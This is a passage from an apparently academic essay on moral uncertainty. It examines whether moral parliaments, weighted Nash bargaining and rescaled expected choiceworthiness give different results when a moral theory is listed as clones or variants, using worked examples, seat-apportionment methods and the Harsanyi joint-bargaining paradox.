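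But delegates can propose new options and trade votes across motions, so two groups that agree about three dishes might disagree about a fourth, or about what to accept in return for their votes. Whether they agree about the choice also depends on how much the parliament decides at once. Newberry and Ord consider parliaments that decide on a single meal, on dinners in general, or on every choice in a person's life. Two variants are more likely to agree about a narrow question. But if the parliament takes each decision separately, delegates can't give way on one matter in exchange for another, and the resulting series of decisions may be worse than another series according to every theory. A parliament that decided everything together would avoid this, but two variants would then agree only if they never differed about anything, which is close to Gustafsson and Torpman's test. Newberry and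 Ord recommend using common sense about the scale of decisions.

Small disagreements can also have large effects. Suppose the ten varieties of utilitarianism each favour a slightly different policy. Each variety values its own policy at 1, the other nine at 0.99 and the egoist policy at 0, while egoism gives no value to any of the utilitarian policies. If every group votes for its own favourite, each utilitarian group expects

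0.09 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.99 = 0.8919

from the lottery. If all 90 utilitarian delegates united behind one of the policies, the group that favoured it would expect 0.9, but the other nine groups would expect 0.891, which is slightly less than before. They therefore have no reason to agree to this. The egoist policy then gets ten votes and each utilitarian policy gets nine, so egoism wins. If the agent had listed utilitarianism as one theory, with one favourite policy, it would have won by 90 to 10.

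This problem arises because the delegates plan for a lottery and, by stipulation, don't know that the option with the most votes will win. If they knew, the utilitarians would quickly unite. If there really were a lottery, the utilitarians' policies would together have a 90% chance of winning.

Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the research organisation's moral parliament software, gives a reason to expect such cases. If every worldview has a different favourite option, plurality voting gives the same result as My Favourite Theory. According to the guide, this is likely to be common when the options are ways of dividing a budget, because there are so many that few worldviews will share an exact favourite.

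Switching to approval voting could help. In Rethink Priorities' version, delegates by default approve every option that gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal one. All 90 utilitarian delegates would then approve all ten of the utilitarian policies. One weakness of approval voting is that an option half the delegates find barely acceptable beats one that 45% think is by far the best. But it would at least prevent egoism from winning because of a 1% difference between variants.

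### Bargaining as a bloc

Even exact clones might cause trouble during the negotiations. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online post inviting readers to work on the model together, calls the model under-specified. For splitting, this matters most at the bargaining stage.

Suppose theory X has 70 delegates and theory Y has 30. Each theory assigns a value of 1 to its own favourite option, 0 to the other's favourite, and 0.8 to a compromise. Without a deal, the lottery has an expected value of 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y. If all the delegates agree to vote for the compromise, both theories get 0.8, and the compromise also wins the real vote.

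Now suppose the agent lists X as two exact clones, with 55 and 15 delegates. The 30 Y delegates make a deal with the party of 15, and all 45 vote for the compromise. Y's delegates now expect 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, which is better than 0.3. X's delegates expect 0.36 from those votes and 0.55 from the party that stayed out, for a total of 0.91. The party of 55 has no reason to join the deal, since Y's delegates have no votes left to offer. When the parliament counts the votes, X's favourite wins by 55 to 45, so Y's delegates gain nothing from the deal they thought had improved their position.

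This example doesn't prove that splitting must change the outcome. A united party of 70 could have offered only 15 of its votes, and the Y delegates might have held out for a deal with the larger of the two clones. Newberry and Ord don't say how the delegates settle on one agreement when several would benefit both sides. Until someone specifies this, we can't tell whether the parliament is split-invariant.

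One remedy would be to have every delegate negotiate alone. X would then have the same 70 delegates under either listing, so any procedure that ignored party names would give the same result. This fits Newberry and Ord's description of delegates voting as individuals, but it requires an explanation of how 100 separate negotiators reach agreement. Alternatively, delegates with identical evaluations could always negotiate as one bloc. This would also deal with exact clones, but groups that differed even slightly would still form separate blocs.

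Separate blocs aren't always at a disadvantage. Rethink Priorities suggests that compromises may be more common when broad worldviews are divided into families of similar ones, because these share more values. Its rule of thumb is that it expects worldviews to compromise on a project only if the project is at least half as promising, by each worldview's standards, as that worldview's top choice. Closely related variants can often meet that threshold, but worldviews focused on different beneficiaries, such as farmed animals and future people, often fall short of it.

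### Whole seats

Delegates come in whole numbers, so each theory's share of the seats has to be rounded. In a parliament of 100 seats, with shares rounded to the nearest whole number, a theory with 1.2% credence gets one seat. If the agent divides the theory into two variants with 0.6% each, each variant gets one seat. If she divides it into three variants with 0.4% each, none of them gets a seat.

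The effect can be much larger than one seat. With seven open questions, Tarsney's agent had 128 commonsense theories with about 0.77% credence each, against 1% for utilitarianism. Each commonsense theory rounds up to one delegate, so commonsense morality gets 128 delegates in a parliament meant to have 100. If she becomes unsure about an eighth question, she has 256 commonsense theories with about 0.39% each, which all round down to zero, leaving utilitarianism's one delegate as the only member of the parliament.

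Legislatures face the same problem when they divide seats among parties or states, and they have several methods that always fill exactly the right number. The Congressional Research Service (2010) describes a family of methods in which officials divide each state's population by a common divisor, chosen so that the rounded results add up to the required total. Jefferson's method rounds every fraction down, Adams's rounds every fraction up, and Webster's rounds to the nearest whole number. Hamilton's method instead gives each state its exact share rounded down, then gives the remaining seats to the states with the largest fractions left over.

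*Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems* (Balinski and Young, 1977) examines whether parties gain seats by merging or splitting. Under Jefferson's method, also called the d'Hondt method, two parties never lose a seat by merging and sometimes gain one. In one example with six parties and 36 seats, two parties with 14.6% and 9.2% of the votes get five and three seats separately, but nine if they merge. Adams's method (which the paper calls the method of smallest divisors) rewards splitting instead. Balinski and Young quote André Sainte-Laguë, who arrived at Webster's method independently, as remarking that it favours neither merging nor splitting.

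Webster's method is neutral in general, but it isn't split-invariant. The next table shows the total seats the 1.2% theory gets under each listing when there are 100 seats and one rival theory has the other 98.8%.

| Method | One theory at 1.2% | Two at 0.6% | Three at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Webster | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Adams | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hamilton | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hamilton's method looks best here, although it has to break ties between the variants to award the seat. Balinski and Young prove that under all four methods, merging two parties changes their total by at most one seat. An agent who splits a theory many times could still gain or lose several seats.

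Balinski and Young favour Jefferson's method partly because they think an electoral system should usually encourage parties to merge. This reason doesn't carry over to moral theories, because a theory can't respond to incentives and an agent has no reason to favour views she happens to describe in broad terms.

Newberry and Ord propose a larger parliament. If all the credences are rational numbers, some number of seats will represent them exactly. With 500 seats, the 1.2% theory gets six in total, whether it is whole, split into two variants with three each, or split into three with two each. The parliament has to be large enough to remove rounding altogether, because adding seats can otherwise make matters worse. Under Hamilton's method, Alabama would have had eight seats in an 1881 House of Representatives with 299 members but only seven in one with 300. Rounding is a problem with the parliament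 metaphor, and an agent can also avoid it easily by giving each theory a vote equal to its exact credence.

### Where the credences come from

So far the agent has divided a fixed amount of credence. A larger parliament does not help if listing more variants increases the total credence she gives them. This happens most clearly when she gives every theory on her list the same weight. Listing nine forms of utilitarianism and one rival would then give utilitarianism 90% of the delegates.

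Few people would knowingly do this, but experiments on probability judgements suggest that people do something similar without realising it. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) studied a standard way of getting probabilities from experts, which is to list events that cover every possibility and ask how likely each one is. Their subjects were biased towards giving every listed event the same probability, so the answers depended on how the experimenters had divided the possibilities. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence. They explain it as people starting from equal probabilities and adjusting them too little to reflect what they believe.

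Fox and Clemen ran five studies. In the first two, they found the bias both for separate events and for continuous quantities, where the experimenter divides a range of numbers into intervals. In the third and fourth, it was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. In the fifth, they found it even among leading experts in decision analysis, the field that designs such procedures. They concluded that earlier explanations for a similar bias in judgements about how systems fail, such as the idea that listed events come to mind more easily, couldn't fully account for their findings.

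The wording of a question can suggest a different division. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes an experiment in which people estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, and people's estimates were biased towards 1/2. When the question was how likely the hottest day of the week was to be Sunday, the wording suggested seven possibilities, and the estimates were biased towards 1/7.

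That experiment comes from a 2003 paper by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of its studies and added to them in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. The sample was 603 Americans recruited online, according to a thesis on the same replication (Ding, 2024). Ding and Feldman called the replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker than in the original, according to *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications. FORRT records the outcome as mixed. The bias is probably real, but its size is less certain.

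A simple formula shows what it could do to a moral parliament. Suppose someone has considered n arguments, k of which support a particular theory, and there are M theories on her list. If she starts by treating them all as equally likely, she might estimate the theory's probability as

(k + 1) / (n + M).

The length of the list matters more when Sophie has considered fewer arguments. Suppose she has considered ten, six for utilitarianism and four for non-consequentialism. With two theories on the list, she gives utilitarianism 7/12, or 58%. If she divides utilitarianism into two forms without considering any new arguments, and shares the six equally between them, their total is 8/13, or 62%. With ten forms, it is 16/21, or 76%.

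These experiments concerned events such as the weather, and credences in moral theories might be different. If anything, the bias seems likely to be worse for moral theories, because people can learn from experience how often Sunday is the hottest day of the week but get no feedback on whether utilitarianism is true.

Partition dependence affects more than probability judgments. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, also found it when people divided money among beneficiaries. It was weaker among people with more relevant experience or stronger preferences. This matters because donors are among the people most likely to use a moral parliament.

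Credences must still sum to 1, so Sophie can't detect the problem by checking her total. She could instead estimate her credence in utilitarianism as a whole, then separately estimate her credence in each form of it and add them up. If the two figures differ, at least one depends on the list.

### Rethink Priorities' tool

Rethink Priorities built its moral parliament tool to help morally uncertain donors decide how to allocate money. A user chooses some worldviews, gives each a number of delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and picks a method for combining the delegates' views. The methods include My Favourite Theory, expected choiceworthiness, several kinds of voting, and a form of Nash bargaining. The delegates then consider up to 19 hypothetical charitable projects in areas such as global health, the arts and the long-term future.

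The tool describes a worldview by how much importance it gives to various considerations, mostly on a scale from 0 to 1. These considerations concern who benefits, whether the beneficiaries exist now or in the future, whether creating good matters as much as preventing harm, what makes outcomes valuable, and how much risk is acceptable. The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals. Users can change any of the numbers, and raising the weight on fish from 0.1 to 0.2 would create a new variant. The tool's list is therefore one selection from an unlimited number of possible worldviews. Rethink Priorities says its staff found it hard to agree on the values, and that many worldviews could plausibly be represented in several ways.

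One of its demonstrations gives every worldview equal representation. This is meant only to show how a project's assumed scale affects the results, not to recommend credences. But anyone who kept that setting would give equal weight to each entry on the list. If five of ten worldviews were consequentialist, they would have 50% of the delegates, and splitting one of them in two would raise this to about 55%.

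Another demonstration, which models the effective altruism community, avoids this problem. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In a 2019 survey of the community, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarian consequentialism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. Rethink Priorities gave utilitarian worldviews two-thirds of the seats, then divided those seats among several variants. A quarter of them went to negative utilitarianism, the view that preventing suffering matters but adding pleasure does not. Because the utilitarian total was fixed first, any further variant would have to take seats from the other utilitarians.

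Even in this parliament, the effect of a split depends on the method. Under My Favourite Theory, the parliament funds projects to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. Most delegates went to two similar worldviews, Total Utilitarianism and Total Welfare Consequentialism, which differ over how much non-hedonic goods matter. Egalitarianism also had many delegates, to represent people who focus on animals. If a user kept dividing the two largest worldviews, Egalitarianism could become the favourite. Under Moral Marketplace, each delegate spends an equal share of the budget, so dividing a worldview into exact clones changes nothing, and dividing it into close variants moves only a little money. This method works for a budget, but not for a choice like Sophie's between killing and refraining.

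Users of the tool have to decide for themselves what their credences should be. Rethink Priorities' funding proposal *Moral parliament tool extensions for donor advising* acknowledges that some donors may not know how to specify them, and suggests adding a short quiz. A quiz would also have to divide moral views into a list of answers, so partition dependence could affect its results. Rethink Priorities also suggests using the tool for groups, with the number of delegates reflecting how much weight each stakeholder should have. Unlike theories, stakeholders can object to how someone has divided them, or divide themselves.

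## Theories that bargain: exact clones and variants

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt fill the gap that Newberry and Ord leave at the bargaining stage. They drop the voting and treat the theories purely as bargainers, choosing between agreements with the weighted Nash solution, with credences as the exponents. The options include lotteries, which are valued at their expected value on each theory. An agreement must be at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory.

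### Why exact clones change nothing

Suppose two theories each favour a different charity, and a budget must be divided between the two charities. If the first theory's charity gets a fraction x, the division is worth x on the first theory and 1 − x on the second. The disagreement point is worth zero on both. John Nash's original solution maximises the unweighted product of the theories' gains, x(1 − x), so each charity gets half. If the agent lists the first theory k times, the product becomes xᵏ(1 − x), which is largest at x = k/(k + 1). Two copies of the theory get two-thirds of the budget for their charity, and nine copies get 90%.

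If each theory has a credence of 1/2, and the k copies of the first theory share its 1/2 in any way, their factors multiply to x^(1/2), because exponents on the same number add. The whole product is then x^(1/2) × (1 − x)^(1/2), so x stays at 1/2 whatever k is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give this argument in a single remark. It works for any number of theories, because two clones with credences α and β that each gain g from an agreement contribute g^α × g^β = g^(α+β), the same as one theory with credence α + β.

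The argument assumes that splitting a theory doesn't move the disagreement point, and that the clones value every lottery alike. Two theories can agree about every choice between certain outcomes and still fail the second condition, because they differ in their attitude to risk. In a case from Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. If both theories are risk-neutral, two of the disagreement points that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider lead her to divide her money 60:40. But if the health theory is risk-averse, and values a fraction h of the money at √h, one of those disagreement points leads her to give health only about half. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's test, an agent who was sure she would never face a risky choice would count the risk-neutral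 and risk-averse health theories as one, even though they bargain differently.

In another respect the condition is looser than it sounds. Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising

p₁ log(gain₁) + p₂ log(gain₂) + … + pₙ log(gainₙ).

Doubling every gain on one theory adds a constant to this sum, so the best option doesn't change. Under expected choiceworthiness, Sophie's decision was reversed by a second form of utilitarianism that ranked every option as the first did but with twice as much at stake. In the bargaining model, listing that second form separately makes no difference.

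In their 2019 working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining "is robust to the individuation of moral theories". Their proof supports this only for exact clones, but an agent who looks closely at her moral views is much more likely to find variants than exact clones.

### Sophie's grant

Suppose Sophie has one grant to award. Programme A helps farm animals, programme B helps people who will live in the distant future, and programme C frees people who are wrongly in prison today. Her 60% credence in utilitarianism is split evenly between a form that counts animals but not future people and a form that counts future people but not animals. Both forms count people alive today, and C would do the same amount of good under either.

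| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism with animals | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Utilitarianism with future people | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Non-consequentialism | 40% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One method for theories without a common unit is to rescale each so that its best available option is worth 1 and its worst 0, then take the credence-weighted sum. All three theories in the table already run from 0 to 1. A and B therefore score 0.3 each, and C scores 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64, so Sophie funds C.

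She could also merge the two forms of utilitarianism before rescaling, since their agreement about people alive today gives them a common unit. Averaged across the two forms, A and B are worth 0.5 each and C is worth 0.4. Rescaling turns these values into 1, 1 and 0. With 60% of the weight on utilitarianism, A and B now score 0.6 each and C scores 0.4, so Sophie funds A or B, even though her moral views haven't changed.

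Averaging alone would leave the scores unchanged, at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for A and B and 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64 for C. The rescaling that follows changes them. The two forms disagree strongly about A and B, and these disagreements cancel out in the average, leaving only a gap of 0.1 between C and the other programmes. Rescaling multiplies this gap by ten, as if utilitarians cared as much about avoiding C as non-consequentialists care about funding it.

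Rescaling by variance, which gives every theory the same spread around its average value, leads to the same reversal. With each theory's worst option set to zero, C beats the other two 1.43 to 0.73 when the forms are separate, but loses 0.85 to 1.27 when Sophie merges them.

The weighted Nash solution also changes. Take each theory's worst available value as its disagreement point, which is zero for all three. If C has probability c, and A and B share the rest equally, each form of utilitarianism gains 0.5 − 0.1c and non-consequentialism gains c. (An equal share is best because the two forms have the same credence and mirror-image values.) The product is

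(0.5 − 0.1c)^0.6 × c^0.4,

which rises all the way to c = 1. Sophie funds C for certain.

Once Sophie merges the two forms, the worst available value for utilitarianism is 0.4, the value of C. The gain for utilitarianism is 0.5 − 0.1c − 0.4 = 0.1(1 − c), and the product is largest at c = 0.4, so C has only a 40% chance and A and B share the other 60%. The result changes because merging moves the disagreement point from zero to 0.4. Zero is the worst value on each form, but no single programme is worth zero on both. If she had kept the disagreement point at zero after merging, she would still have funded C for certain.

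Merging can change the result even with a fixed disagreement point. Suppose two theories have equal credence. The first values option A at 1 and B at 0, and the second values A at 0 and B at 0.8. With zero as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss between A and B. Choosing either option for certain would make the product of the theories' gains zero, because one theory would gain nothing. But a merged theory that averages their values gives A 0.5 and B 0.4, so it chooses A for certain and the second theory gains nothing.

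### Combining comparable theories first

*Moral Uncertainty* takes a "divide and conquer" approach, seeking the right rule for each kind of information that theories might provide, such as whether we can compare their units. Sophie's grant is a mixed case because she can compare the two forms of utilitarianism with each other but not with non-consequentialism. She has to decide whether to combine the comparable theories first or rescale all three at once.

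Combining them first uses everything she knows. If the grant mattered ten times as much on the form with animals as on the form with future people, rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 would discard that information. Tarsney's classes of comparable theories, which he used for coarse-grained My Favourite Theory, would make this merging systematic. The drawback, as Sophie's case shows, is that a family of theories gets its full weight on whatever small matter its members don't disagree about.

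She could avoid this by giving the whole family one scale, based on the average spread of its members rather than the spread of their average. Both forms have a spread of 1 in this example, so neither would change, and C would win by 0.64 to 0.3. This would also preserve the information about relative stakes. The result would still depend partly on her list, because a form she entered as one theory might itself be an average of several that disagree. Listing those separately would raise the average spread and reduce the family's influence.

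Sophie could instead measure spread over all possible options, rather than the few that are available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this approach broad. Two forms of utilitarianism that agree about most possible options would keep most of their spread when averaged, even if they disagreed sharply about one grant. This seems the better remedy for close variants. But Sophie must then specify the possible options, and the result can depend on whether she includes options that are inferior according to every theory.

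Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat expected choiceworthiness with rescaled theories as the main competitor to bargaining. They tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness in their working paper, but in the abstract of the version published in 2024 they leave open which is better. Both approaches are sensitive to variants, so this problem doesn't help settle the question.

### Choosing a disagreement point

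Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three main candidates for the disagreement point. The first gives each theory its worst available value, as above. The second is the random dictator, a lottery that picks each theory's favourite option with probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The third is some external outcome that doesn't depend on the theories' values for the available options, such as doing nothing.

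Splitting a theory into exact clones changes none of these. The clones have the same worst value and the same value for doing nothing, and in the lottery their shares go to the same favourite. Splitting it into variants can change them, as the chance of funding programme C shows.

| Disagreement point | Two forms listed separately | Two forms merged |
|---|---|---|
| Worst available values | 100% | 40% |
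| Random dictator | 40% | 40% |
| Doing nothing, worth 0 on every theory | 100% | 100% |

Using the worst available values also causes problems when someone adds a bad option. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah has four grant applications and divides his credence between two forms of utilitarianism.

| Proposal | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
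| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

The migraine research affects his decision, although it shouldn't, since neither theory ranks it above the leaflets and one ranks it far below. Suppose his credences are equal. Without the migraine research, the worst values are 10 and 0, and disease eradication wins with gains of 5 and 9, because cash transfers gain nothing on the first theory. With it, the worst values are −50 and 0, and cash transfers win. Their gains are 60 and 10, with a product of 600, while disease eradication has gains of 65 and 9, with a product of 585. Rescaling each theory by its range produces the same switch.

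Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring dominated options when setting the disagreement point or the scale. An option is dominated if some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. This solves Abdullah's problem as they describe it, but whether an option is dominated depends on which theories are on the list. Suppose Abdullah moves a tenth of a percentage point of credence from the humans-only theory to a variant that gives extra weight to severe pain. The variant assigns the same values as the original to the first three proposals but assigns 11 to the migraine research. The research is then no longer dominated, the worst value on the all-species theory falls back to −50, and Abdullah switches from disease eradication to cash transfers. If he had averaged the variant with the original theory, the research would have stayed dominated and he would have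 funded disease eradication.

The random dictator seems more stable in Sophie's case, but only because no lottery over the three programmes improves on it for every theory. When such an improvement exists, regrouping can matter. Suppose C is worth 0.6 to both forms of utilitarianism and nothing to non-consequentialism, which favours a fourth programme, D, that is worthless to utilitarians. If the two forms are separate and the talks fail, A and B each have a 30% chance, and each form expects 0.3. If Sophie merges them, their joint favourite is C, and a 60% chance of C gives them 0.36. They then have nothing to gain from a deal with non-consequentialism, so D keeps its 40% chance. Splitting utilitarianism weakens its bargaining position, because the separate forms have more to gain from a deal and part of the benefit goes to non-consequentialism. The Nash solution then gives C a 56% chance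 and D 44%.

The random dictator also isn't well defined when a theory has two equally good favourites and another theory prefers one of them. Merging can create such ties, as it did between A and B.

An external disagreement point stays the same when Sophie regroups her theories, because the value of doing nothing on a merged theory is the average of its values on the members. But it can give some theories a veto. In Sophie's original choice, she can either kill one person to save ten or do nothing. On the non-consequentialist theory, any chance of killing is worse than doing nothing, so no agreement is possible and she refrains, whatever her credences. Suppose instead that she is certain of utilitarianism but has 1% credence in a form of it on which refraining is better. If she lists this form separately, it has a veto and she refrains, but if she merges it with the other 99%, and the same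 amount is at stake on both, killing is much better on the merged theory and she kills the one.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a milder version of this problem. A theory with very low credence can determine the choice if the disagreement point is much worse than any available option on the high-credence theory, but only slightly worse on the low-credence one. So none of the three candidates is safe against regrouping in general. Doing nothing at least stays fixed, and it would be a reasonable choice in cases like the grant, where it is a poor outcome on every theory.

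### One decision or several

As in the moral parliament, the result also depends on how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and a commonsense theory, on which the choice about killing matters much more.

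| Jenny's plan | Total utilitarianism | Commonsense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over both decisions together, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. If they bargain over each decision separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each, for an expected value of 0 on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this dependence on how decisions are grouped a serious weakness, because nobody can plan a whole life at once and any smaller unit seems arbitrary.

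Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend the bargaining approach against this objection in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. In a preprint of the paper, they propose that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, so she should. Their proposal seems sensible, but whether two forms of the commonsense theory that disagree only about charity are clones or variants would then depend on how far ahead Jenny can plan.

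### Agents that learn

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman built two of these ideas into artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Their first method, Nash voting, is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no voter can do better by changing only its own vote, and is different from the Nash bargaining solution. The theories learn to vote tactically, and *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* explains that this can make the agent fail to respond to how much each theory has at stake and can also make it overlook a compromise.

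Variance voting, their second method, is meant to represent each theory's preferences faithfully. For each theory, the agent learns the value of every action in every state it might reach, counting later consequences. It divides these values by a measure of how much they vary between actions, averaged over the states it encounters, and sums the results across theories, weighted by its credence in each. Ecoffet and Lehman showed that, under certain assumptions, a form of this method follows from Nash voting if the theories vote on how to rescale their values instead of voting directly on actions. They also found a case in which variance voting violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice among the others.

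Exact clones again change nothing. With variants, a learning agent has the same problem as in Sophie's grant, and a second one because the states it encounters depend on how it behaves. If merging two theories changes its behaviour, the agent visits different states, and the variances of all the other theories change too.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planning model in which an agent considers several moral theories and settles conflicts between them by argument. The model ranks the theories instead of assigning them credences. A higher theory takes priority over a lower one, and ties are possible. An agent that splits a theory therefore has no weight to divide and can give both copies the same rank. The copies would affect the result only if the method counted how many theories at a given rank support an action.

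*Accounting for Context* (2026) keeps credences and examines how the context of a decision affects them and so changes the result of aggregation. Sophie's grant suggests that the effect of such shifts could depend heavily on how the designer groups the theories. Suppose a new context moves five percentage points of her credence from utilitarianism with future people to utilitarianism with animals, leaving them at 25% and 35%. If she rescales all three theories by range at once, C still wins with 0.64, against 0.35 for A and 0.25 for B. If she merges the two forms of utilitarianism first, A wins with 0.6, against 0.4 for C, and B, which was tied for first place before the shift, drops to 0.05.

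### Giving each theory a share

Many donors who are unsure which cause matters most want to split their money between causes. The weighted Nash solution can recommend this, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it rates tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winning cause just as highly. They doubt that these donors would be equally satisfied with the coin toss.

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) considers a different kind of internal bargaining, in which each theory gets a share of the agent's resources in proportion to her credence in it. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this into Moral Marketplace Theory. Each theory can spend its share as it recommends, and the disagreement point is the outcome if they all do. The theories depart from it only if a deal would be better for every theory involved.

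If there are no deals to make, this works like the Moral Marketplace method in Rethink Priorities' tool, so clones change nothing and close variants change little. But the shares have to follow credences, and partition dependence is a risk here too. Lloyd notes that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks.

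When there are deals to make, even exact clones can cause trouble. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which favours a contraception charity. If each theory spends half her money on its favourite, the effects cancel out. Both theories also see some value in preventing malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the result is worth

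10f − 10c + 3m

on total utilitarianism and

−10f + 10c + 3m

on anti-natalism. The disagreement point is worth 0 on both, and the Nash solution is to give everything to the malaria charity.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted Nash product and say in a note that the difference is unimportant for their purposes. It matters if Jane lists total utilitarianism as two clones with 25% each. The clones start with the same total money as the single theory did, so the disagreement point doesn't change, but their gain now enters the product twice. With nothing going to contraception, she has to maximise (3 + 7f)² × (3 − 13f), and about 1% of her money goes to the fertility charity. With three clones it is nearly 7%, and with ten it is 17%. Using credences as exponents would fix this, and the malaria charity would get everything however many clones she listed. One could object that credence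 would then count twice, once in the shares and once in the bargaining. But the number of entries is no better a basis for deciding who benefits from a deal.

Some choices involve nothing that an agent can divide. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to its credence. The theories can make deals before the draw. If they don't, the winning theory decides, as a "random dictator". Since many people dislike leaving moral decisions to chance, the preprint also offers a version in which the agent chooses the option that would have been most likely under the lottery. In this version, Sophie's grant again depends on how the theories are grouped. If the two forms of utilitarianism are separate, A and B have probabilities of 30% each and C has 40%, so she funds C. If she merges them and the merged theory settles on A, then A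 has 60% and she funds A.

Lloyd's own version of the approach replaces the Nash solution with a rule he calls Position Maximin, partly because some moral theories don't value lotteries at the average of their outcomes. The rule considers only deals that are at least as good as the disagreement point for every theory and that can't be improved for one theory without becoming worse for another. For each theory, a deal's score is the fraction of these deals that are no better on that theory. The rule picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. A duplicate theory gives each deal the same score as the original, so adding it doesn't change any deal's lowest score. The rule therefore ignores exact clones without using weights.

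The lack of weights is a drawback when theories have variants. Lloyd gives an example in which three theories rank three possible deals XYZ, ZYX and YXZ, and all rank the disagreement point below these deals. Y wins because no theory ranks it lowest of the three. Without the second theory, Z would drop out, since both remaining theories rank Y above it, and X and Y would tie. The second theory therefore breaks the tie in favour of Y, and it does so whether it has 1% credence or 40%, as long as the disagreement point remains the worst outcome for every theory.

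## Coalitions that bargain as one or as many

Unlike moral theories, people and organisations can choose whether to bargain jointly or separately, and they have a reason to choose whichever gets them more. In the simplest bargaining problem, joining forces gets them less, though most people would expect it to help.

Suppose three people must agree on how to divide one unit of money, and none of them gets anything if they fail. The unweighted Nash solution gives each person 1/3. If two of them form a union and negotiate as one party, each party gets 1/2. The union's members split their half and get 1/4 each, less than the 1/3 they would have got separately. John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that a person can be worse off bargaining as a member of a coalition than alone. Economists call this the Harsanyi paradox, or the joint-bargaining paradox.

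The same thing happens in larger groups. If c people out of n unite, there are n − c + 1 parties left, and each member of the union gets

1 / (c × (n − c + 1)).

This is less than 1/n whenever a union has at least two members and leaves somebody out. When nine people out of ten unite, they get 1/18 each instead of 1/10, and the one outsider gets half the money.

Exact clones of a theory shared a fixed credence, but here every party has the same weight. The two people therefore hold two-thirds of the total weight when apart and half when together, so breaking up their union is a weight-adding split. Everyone has an incentive to make such a split. If four people form two pairs, each person gets 1/4, as if nobody had united. But if one pair then breaks up, its members get 1/3 each, and the members of the remaining pair get 1/6 each.

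Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, proposed a general solution for coalitions that bargain with one another. As Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, write it, the solution maximises

(x₁ − d₁)^(1/c₁) × (x₂ − d₂)^(1/c₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)^(1/cₙ),

where xᵢ is what person i gets, dᵢ is what she gets at the disagreement point, and cᵢ is the number of people in her coalition. The exponents within each coalition add up to 1, however many members it has. Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox in the published version of their paper, from 2004, by counting "rights to talk". Two people who negotiate separately have two such rights. When they merge, they have one between them, which improves the outsider's position.

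The paradox arises under other formulas too, since Bergantiños and colleagues prove that five other solutions, which economists developed for a wider class of games, select the same division in bargaining problems of this kind. One of the assumptions behind the solution also makes the result easier to accept. If the members of a coalition are interchangeable, each must get what she would get if she alone negotiated for them all. This stops a coalition from getting a larger share by sending more negotiators. A firm that sends ten lawyers should presumably get no more than a firm that sends one. But the same assumption means that the union of two people counts as one negotiator instead of two.

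### Keeping the right to talk

In *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga (2005) treats the right to talk as the right to make a proposal. In his procedure, a random member of each coalition proposes a division to the other members. If every coalition accepts its member's proposal, one of the proposals is chosen at random, and everyone outside the proposing coalition can accept or reject it. If it is rejected, either the players start again or the proposing coalition drops out and its members get only what each can achieve alone.

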